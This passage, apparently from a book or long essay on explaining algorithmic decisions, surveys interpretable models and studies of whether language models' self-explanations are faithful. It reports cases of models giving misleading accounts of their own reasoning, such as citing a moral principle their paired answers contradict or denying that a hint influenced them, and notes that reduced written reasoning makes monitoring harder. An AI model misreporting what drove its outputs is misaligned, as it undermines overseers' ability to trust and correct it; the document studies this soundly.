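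Darwiche and Hirth (2020), however, show in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* how to compute exact explanations for certain classifiers. They convert the classifier into a logical formula that gives the same output for every input. From the formula, they compute a "sufficient reason", a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In one of their examples, a college admits everyone who has passed the entrance exam and has at least one of four other characteristics: a previous application, high grades, work experience or a rich home town. Susan, a first-time applicant with no work experience, has passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town.

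Susan's admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that she passed the exam and has high grades, and the other is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The college may well be able to defend admitting people for their grades, but it would have a much harder time defending a preference for rich towns. Darwiche and Hirth's method treats the two reasons alike. They do provide a way to detect bias, but a person first has to tell the program which features should not affect the decision.

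Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual describes what a system's output depends on, and that this dependence need not match anything in the world. They compare it to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this person would not have trusted a Leo, but that only explains the trust and doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

Post hoc methods also leave out the choice of label, which may need defending more than any feature does. They divide the output among the features, or search for changes to the features that would alter it, and the label isn't one of the features. A patient who missed out on extra care because of the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could receive a flawless account of how each item in her insurance records affected her score without learning that the program was predicting her bills.

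## Models simple enough to read

A developer can avoid post hoc explanations by training an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Georgia's parole formula is an example, apart from its unpublished constant. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for using such models whenever a decision can seriously harm someone.

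1. A post hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because an explanation that did would simply be the model.
2. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones.
3. In decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment, a wrong explanation or an unnoticed fault does serious harm.
4. So these decisions should use interpretable models.

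On the first premise, Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and nobody can tell which cases those are. This is a fair objection to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one, but not to every statement about a single case. For example, the statement that an applicant would have got a loan with an income of £45,000 can be exactly true of the lender's system, however complicated it is.

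Rudin's appendix describes a model that refuses a loan if any of several hundred conditions is met, one of which might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. Nobody would read the whole model, but the lender could give each refused applicant a short, exact explanation by showing her the condition she met. The first premise therefore doesn't rule out good explanations of large models. Still, an applicant who sees only that condition can't find faults in the others.

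Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of the items wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With three items it would be about 3 per cent. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which would be obvious if the formula were public.

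Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Companies may object that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score is hard to game, since people would have to become better borrowers to improve a well-designed credit score. This argument works for credit, and also for factors such as age in parole decisions, which people can't change. It works less well for spam filters, because spammers who could read the rules would write messages that avoid triggering them.

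### A short rule list for predicting new charges

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, tested the second premise against COMPAS. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial. The label was whether prosecutors charged the person with a new crime within two years. Their program, CORELS, produced this model:

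1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Training by small nudges doesn't work for rules like these, so CORELS searches for the list with the lowest total of

share of training cases misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules

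The second term keeps the list short, because an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point, which is about 31 people in a training set of this size.

CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These make nearly 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. It can skip most of them because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't undo an earlier mistake. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.350, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5 per cent of all the cases. Any list that begins with those two rules will total at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards them all. If two beginnings cover the same people, it keeps only the more accurate one.

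The search ends when the program has examined or ruled out every list, which proves the remaining one is the best. CORELS usually finds this list within seconds and takes about ten minutes to complete the proof. The guarantee covers only lists built from those conditions and judged on the training cases. Another kind of model might do better, and the list might not do as well on new people.

To check performance on new people, Angelino and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of the records and tested on the rest, in ten rounds. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between rounds. The researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a yes, which discards some of the detail in its ten-point scale. For both Black and white defendants, the lists had much the same error rates as COMPAS, so they were no more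 even-handed despite being readable.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that an even simpler model, a linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which they describe as having 137 features. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, returned to the Broward data and found that their logistic regression was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

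None of these models is very accurate. In the sample that Lin and colleagues used, police rearrested 48 per cent of the people, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 52 per cent of the time. One reason simple models do about as well as COMPAS may be that the available records contain little else that would improve predictions. When Lin and colleagues added ten features, including employment and substance use, in data from two other states, their logistic regression ranked people by risk more accurately. A formula with 15 features is still fairly easy to read, but the improvement suggests that two or three features may not always be enough.

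### Asthma and pneumonia

Additive models are more flexible than Georgia's formula but keep its basic form:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. Georgia's formula subtracts 0.049 for every year of age, whether the man is 20 or 60. An additive model could instead let the risk fall steeply during a man's twenties and then level off. People read the model by looking at a graph of each curve. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, and people can draw these terms as coloured maps.

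*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses such a model to revisit a problem from the 1990s. A group of institutions had wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a separate program that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

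The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

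The problem was the label. It recorded whether patients died after the treatment they received, but an admission decision depends on how likely they are to die without that treatment.

The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but not what else might need fixing. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

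Two decades later, the additive model didn't require giving up accuracy. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352, using 46 features. They measured how often a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and the additive model 0.854, or 0.858 when it also used pairs of features. The additive model's scores are about the same as those of the 1990s neural networks.

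The graphs showed the asthma effect again, and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list, and explains that the 1990s team missed the chest pain and heart disease patterns because the rule-learning program produced no rules about them. An expert can repair the model by flattening the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

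Readability helped here because the people reading the model knew some medicine. A reader who had never heard of asthma would have seen nothing odd in the graph, and doctors could have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations, however carefully they read the model. The right repair also depends on what the model is for. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. For that prediction, a history of asthma is a reason to expect fewer deaths. A hospital would see the same curve as an insurer, and couldn't tell from the curve alone that it shouldn't use the model the same way.

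### How much accuracy readable models give up

Most direct comparisons on tables of data support Rudin's second premise. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of research on predicting reoffending, found that logistic regression performed about as well as random forests.

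The scores were even closer in a medical comparison reported in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). An additive model scored 0.8430, and TabICL, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, scored 0.8440. The additive model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

Broader comparisons look worse for readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, ranked in the top three along with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The additive model ranked below all three. Newer networks have moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a lead of more than 200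 points over every model outside its own family, which means it should win at least three in four comparisons.

These ratings are consistent with the small gaps in the other comparisons, because Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. A network that was always better by 0.001 would have a very high rating but make almost no difference to a hospital. But the gap can also be large. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

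An additive model can also be hard to read in practice. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in such models are often too jagged to check against what experts know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 maps, each with a single smooth hill or valley. Its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, which was higher than the 49 of an additive model with unrestricted pairs but well below the 100 of a standard one without pairs.

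Finding a good readable model takes work as well. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). For yes-or-no labels, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would do well. So a company that has tried only one readable method hasn't shown that an opaque model is necessary. Rudin expects a readable model to exist in many cases because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. That is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't guarantee success.

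Some systems are readable only in their last step. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that computes each output as a weighted average of training labels and shows the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of TabICL's. A borrower who was refused a loan could see which past borrowers counted most against her. But a neural network calculates how similar she is to each of them, and she could not check that step.

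### Pictures and text

Unlike a column in a table, a single pixel means almost nothing to people, and a short rule about pixels would be both inaccurate and unhelpful. Text is difficult for a similar reason. A moderator can tell when somebody repeats a slur to condemn it, but no short list of words captures that difference. For many such tasks, no known simple model is as accurate as a large neural network, so Rudin's proposed law would allow the network. Insisting on a simple model anyway could do harm, since losing one percentage point of accuracy means misreading another thousand scans in every 100,000.

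For pictures, Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network itself. One design compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, and might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons have an advantage over a saliency map because they are steps in the calculation. However, people can't read the standard of resemblance that the network learns.

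In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) had networks predict features that people have names for, and then predict the label from those features alone. For knee X-rays, the first stage estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage uses these estimates to grade the arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that estimate and get a new grade.

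The table compares a standard network with such a model trained in three ways. "Separate" means the second stage learns from the true concepts, and "in sequence" means it learns from the first stage's estimates. In joint training, both stages learn together, so errors in the final label also change how the network estimates the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
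|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on photographs of 200 bird species. According to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), such models are still less accurate than standard image models.

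They also need labels for every concept, not just for the final answer. Radiologists had already recorded the ten concepts for the X-rays, but most collections have no concept labels. The bird photographs came with labels for 112 attributes, such as wing colour, but these were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, including any whose wings were out of view. A network trained this way may report "black wings" because the bird looks like a crow. Developers can now have other models produce the concept labels, but *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* warns that these labels can be unreliable too.

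Information can also leak past the concepts, because the first stage passes on a number for each concept instead of a yes or no. Under joint training, a slightly higher number for "black wings" could come to signal something else that helps identify the species, such as the background. Checking the concepts might not reveal this. In the bird experiment, the jointly trained model got 3.1 per cent of the concepts wrong, slightly less than the 3.4 per cent for the separately trained model. Koh and colleagues attribute the jointly trained model's better species predictions to its freedom to modify the concepts, but their figures don't show how much of the gain came from leakage. If there was leakage, an explanation that cited black wings would leave out part of what produced the answer.

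Even without leakage, a model may rely on a sensibly named concept that merely happens to accompany the right answer. *AnyBottle* (2026) therefore recommends that someone who knows the subject check the concepts, which is feasible because it selects only a few dozen for a task.

### Disputing a rule

A 20-year-old man with no record can see from the Broward list that it predicts a new charge because of his age and sex, and that a woman of the same age with no record would get the opposite prediction. He doesn't need an expert to explain this, and the court can't choose a more convenient explanation. He can therefore dispute the actual reasons for the prediction, and might argue that no court should count a person's sex against them.

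Angelino and colleagues write that the rules in such a list "provide a reason for each prediction". The rules do provide the criterion, but they don't answer his objection, just as Georgia's formula doesn't justify the weight it puts on age. A court that wanted to detain him would have to explain why his sex should count, and how many people it is willing to lock up needlessly to prevent one crime. Angelino and colleagues warn against using the lists to make policy, partly because they leave out the costs of both correct and mistaken predictions of a new charge.

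The data don't determine which list to use. In about three of the ten training rounds, CORELS added a rule predicting yes for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A man of 24 with two priors therefore gets a yes or a no depending on which nine-tenths of the records the program used. Rudin sees this kind of choice as an advantage, because experts can pick whichever of the equally accurate models makes most sense to them. If they do, the man of 24 would need to ask them why they picked theirs, because the list doesn't contain their reasons.

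## Systems that state their own reasons

The experts who choose between rule lists and the people who label training data could write down their reasons. A system could then learn from both the reasons and the answers, and output a reason with each new answer. Researchers have built such systems for years, and language models now state reasons for almost anything on request. But these systems learn to give reasons much as they learn to give answers, so it is hard to tell whether a stated reason influenced the answer.

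### Labelling the reasons

In 2007 Omar Zaidan and colleagues introduced a collection of 2,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative. In 1,800 of them, people had also marked "rationales", the passages that supported the label. A typical review has 32 sentences, about 8 of which are rationales.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used the collection to train two neural networks that classify a review as positive or negative from a weighted sum of its sentences. One learned the weights from the positive and negative labels alone. The other learned to predict which sentences a person would mark as rationales, and weighted each sentence by that probability. The network trained with rationales classified about 90 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with about 88.5 per cent for the other.

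Each network explains a classification by displaying the three sentences with the largest weights. Online workers compared the two networks' explanations for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 43 per cent of the reviews and the other network's for 20 per cent, and rated the rest equal. In the examples Strout and colleagues print, the network trained without rationales tended to pick sentences about the plot, while the other picked sentences giving the reviewer's opinions.

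When both networks misjudged a review, the rationale-trained one tended to display sentences that supported its mistaken verdict, while the other displayed more sentences that supported the correct one. Strout and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion. But if the pattern is general, training on rationales makes explanations more convincing even when the verdict is wrong, and readers see fewer sentences that could alert them to the error.

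People can also write their reasons out in full. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair describing an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed, a worker explained that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. The workers saw the label before they wrote, so they were giving reasons for somebody else's answer.

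Correct explanations were much harder to produce through shortcuts than correct labels. Some words are strong clues to the label. For example, "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair predicted 66% of the labels correctly. When Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7% were correct. Asking for explanations therefore reveals some shortcuts that measuring label accuracy would miss.

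They then tried different ways of producing a label and an explanation together. In one design, the network chose a label and then wrote an explanation that started from it. Training minimised this total:

0.6 × error in the label + 0.4 × error in the explanation

The total does not reward the network for reporting what led it to the label. In the other design, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

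| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, then label | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with a mechanism for focusing on particular words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The figure of 34.68 per cent covers only the 80 pairs that the network had labelled correctly. In about two-thirds of those, it gave a bad reason for the right answer. Putting the explanation first guarantees that it affects the label, because the second network receives no other input. But the first network could still have produced that explanation because of a word like "nobody". The second network may also respond more to the phrasing than to the content, since people's explanations usually reveal the label through phrases such as "does not imply".

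### Pairing each decision with a reason

In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) propose a method that works with any ordinary classifier. They compare it to training a loan officer, whose supervisor goes through past applications and gives the right decision and the reason for each, such as "insufficient salary". The method joins the decision and the reason into one label, "reject, insufficient salary", and trains the classifier on these combined labels. When the classifier labels a new case, the program splits the label back into a decision and a reason.

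The simplest test used noughts and crosses. Four rules (win, block, threaten or take an empty square) determined the preferred move in each of 4,520 positions and supplied the reason for it. The network chose the preferred move in 97.4 per cent of the test positions and gave the right reason in 96.3 per cent. When trained without the reasons, it chose the preferred move in 96.5 per cent, so learning them didn't reduce its accuracy.

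The second test used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, labelled by whether the borrower later fell seriously behind on payments. The data included no reasons, so Hind and colleagues generated them from two short rules about credit history. The rules correctly predicted the outcome for 72 per cent of borrowers. TED requires every reason to agree with its label, so the researchers changed the labels of the borrowers who didn't fit the rules. The classifier then gave the right reason 99.4 per cent of the time.

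Hind and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may be artificially high. The classifier had learned two rules from data altered to fit them, and the reasons had no known connection with why any real borrower fell behind. A later paper on the method, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), concedes that explaining a default from a loan application "is not a trivial matter". A moderator can explain why she labelled a comment toxic, but nobody chose the label on a default or an arrest, so no labeller can supply the reason for it.

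The method is more promising for human judgements. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) tested more elaborate versions on chemical odours and skin cancer, and found that systems could reliably learn meaningful explanations, which sometimes improved accuracy.

### Reasons people would give

Hind and colleagues say that TED "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" rather than examine how a model reaches its output. Suppose a lender's officers refused many applicants, citing "insufficient salary", and most of those applicants lived in a few poor districts. A classifier could learn to predict both the refusal and the reason from the postcode. It would then refuse a new applicant from one of those districts and output "insufficient salary". Her salary may well be too low, which would give the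 lender a good reason to refuse her, but the classifier did not use her salary to produce its output.

TED can output only reasons that experts have listed in advance. Hind and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an auditor can read every reason the lender might refuse a loan. But no lender would list "you live in the wrong district", so a classifier that used the postcode could not output that reason. If a trainer taught Brandom's parrot to add "because it's scarlet", the parrot would be similarly limited to the reasons it was taught.

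Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They learn first from an enormous amount of text in which people give reasons, then from people's preferences between answers. Both kinds of training teach a model what a good reason looks like, but neither compares the reason with what produced the model's answer. A reason a language model gives for its own output is called a self-explanation.

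*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that self-explanations can be unfaithful. In one test, the researchers gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on a new question and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

Tests like this become less useful as models improve, because such cues seldom change newer models' answers. When a cue has no effect, there is no influence for the model's explanation to disclose, so the test gives no information about its other explanations. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

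### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-step test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation reports how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
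2. The researchers pick a second real case from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the second case. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

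NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 per cent, which means the explanations eliminated a third of the errors. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models served as predictors. Explanations improved their predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

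The NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, where people may care most about the reasons. Some errors were unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran two of the models many times. A perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of 77.8 per cent for one and 91.0 per cent for the other. The actual figures were about 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

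Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and about 6 to 9 per cent for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they list.

In one of the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women. By its stated principle, the model should have continued again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

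Philosophers have defended versions of this principle. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the principle explained the choice. Together, the two answers suggest that the victims' sex made the difference, although a single pair can't rule out chance.

The wider results mostly don't support the idea that models hide their prejudices behind respectable principles. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think most of the unfaithfulness they found arises because the relevant considerations are hard to put into words.

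### How much models know about themselves

An explanation could help a predictor without drawing on any special knowledge of the model it describes, since any sensible argument for the same answer might be enough. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

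| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was more useful than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This held even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage could come from models rereading their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models don't write any before answering and still had a small advantage.

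In the same table, another model's explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so little of the benefit depends on self-knowledge. Any capable model could supply most of what made the explanations useful by arguing for the same answer, much as one loan officer could guess why another had refused an applicant.

The result still counts against a stronger claim by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026). In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, because a model writes an explanation in the same way as it writes anything else. If that were entirely true, a model should have no advantage over a stronger model in explaining its own answers. They are more convincing when they point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer, as can something as small as a missing comma. A test that compares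 two similar prompts may therefore pick up differences unrelated to the stated reason.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested more directly whether a model can correctly explain its own answers. They had a model classify a text, asked it for the smallest edit that would change its answer, and then had it classify the edited text. If the answer stayed the same, the model had misidentified what its answer depended on.

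They gave film reviews and pairs of sentences from e-SNLI to ten models from two older families, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights. Larger models were better at changing their own answers, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the leading commercial models, and suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

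Passing this test is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. If a model changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review, the edit will probably change the model's own verdict, but it would change almost any other reader's verdict too.

In one version of the prompt, the model first had to identify the main reasons for its answer and then edit the text accordingly. This brought its edits closer to the passages that people had marked as rationales, but made them less likely to change the model's answer. The explanations therefore described the model less well, and judging them by their resemblance to human reasons would have favored the worse method.

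### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Human labels can't teach a model to give faithful explanations, because people don't know what influenced the model. The right explanation also differs between models, since a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses labels produced from each model's own behaviour.

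In their main example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take the credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the answer switches from "helpful" to "credit", the word influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the word. Otherwise, the explanation should leave it out. The researchers also insert hints from the user, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

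Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation, over many cases, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score zero. If 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't, a model that mentions 83 of the influential ones and 17 of the others scores 0.66.

They first fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on yes-or-no labels that recorded whether an insertion had changed the answer. Training raised the correlation between the models' guesses and the truth from almost zero to between 0.54 and 0.66 on new cases of the same kind. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to explain their answers, the models usually failed to mention the insertion's influence, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected the decision.

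Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which favours those of a model's many attempts that earn a reward. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. This raised the faithfulness score for user hints from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and the scores for single inserted words to 0.536 and 0.404. The training also helped on other sets of questions, but much less with a different kind of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on user hints, and Qwen didn't show even that improvement.

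The higher scores may not come entirely from better explanations. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions were influential, and they never updated those labels. If training shifted a model's answers towards the old labels, the score would rise even if disclosure didn't improve. The researchers didn't measure how far the answers shifted or whether accuracy fell. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives people less to examine.

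Even a system that fully disclosed its reasons could have bad ones. "I chose A because your teacher believes it" can be a faithful explanation and still be a poor reason for choosing A. The disclosure is useful because it lets readers discount the answer, whereas a fluent argument for A that left out the teacher would have hidden the weakness.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

AI companies have a different motive for training models on reasons. They want models to behave well in situations that no rule covers, as a doctor can who knows why tetracycline is bad for children. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and organised it around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and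 values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

Writing the values down doesn't ensure that a model acts on them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and was exploring training methods to help them internalise the Spec's principles. The article compares the approach to Anthropic's, which guides models with a written set of principles that Anthropic calls a constitution.

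Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations point to the same answer. This is a serious problem for teaching reasons. If a user in an example asks for help with something dishonest, harmful and against the user's own interests, the model should refuse, but it cannot learn from the example which consideration mattered or what to do when they conflict. The toxic comments that all contained both an attack and a swear word present the same difficulty. Adding a written reason to each example helps only if the model learns to apply the reason, and a model could learn to repeat it instead.

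The best evidence that training on reasons worked would come from cases where the rule conflicts with its purpose, such as a child who will die without tetracycline. Developers would have to keep such cases out of the training data, since otherwise the model could have learned the exceptions.

### Reading internal activity as text

Developers can also try to find out what influenced a model without relying on what it writes. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. If people could interpret those numbers, they could compare them with the model's explanation.

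This is becoming more urgent because models write down less of what leads to their answers, so a person who reads only the text will miss more of what they do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

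Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, but this has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Lindsey says the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

A common way to build a translator is to train a second language model to describe the activations of the first. Like any system that learns to produce text, the translator can write a plausible description of something that isn't there. Researchers can check a description by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as expected. For example, if a translation indicates that a model relied on a prisoner's home address, they can suppress the part of the activations that seems to represent the address and run the model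 again.

A successful check would be good evidence of what caused the output. It could show that a prisoner's youth had no effect on his score, even though the system cited it as a reason. If the check showed that his address affected the score instead, the parole board would still have to decide whether an address is an acceptable reason to keep someone in prison.

### Explanations as arguments

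It is hard to establish what drove an output, but people can judge whether a stated reason is good without knowing where it came from. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In a hospital, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could also argue for different conclusions, which would make a persuasive but mistaken argument more likely to be challenged.

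Stating reasons works well when the reader can check the argument. A doctor who reads that a patient's low blood pressure points to an infection can look at the chart and knows whether low blood pressure can be a sign of infection. A patient may only be able to judge whether the argument sounds convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also insist that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. That seems too strong for the doctor, who can confirm the diagnosis independently, but it is right for a prisoner who needs to know which item in his file to contest.

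### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case in which an argument can be judged on its own. Hind and colleagues describe a proof as an explanation that anyone trained in the field can verify, because mathematicians agree on the rules. The researchers know of no comparable standard for explanations outside mathematics.

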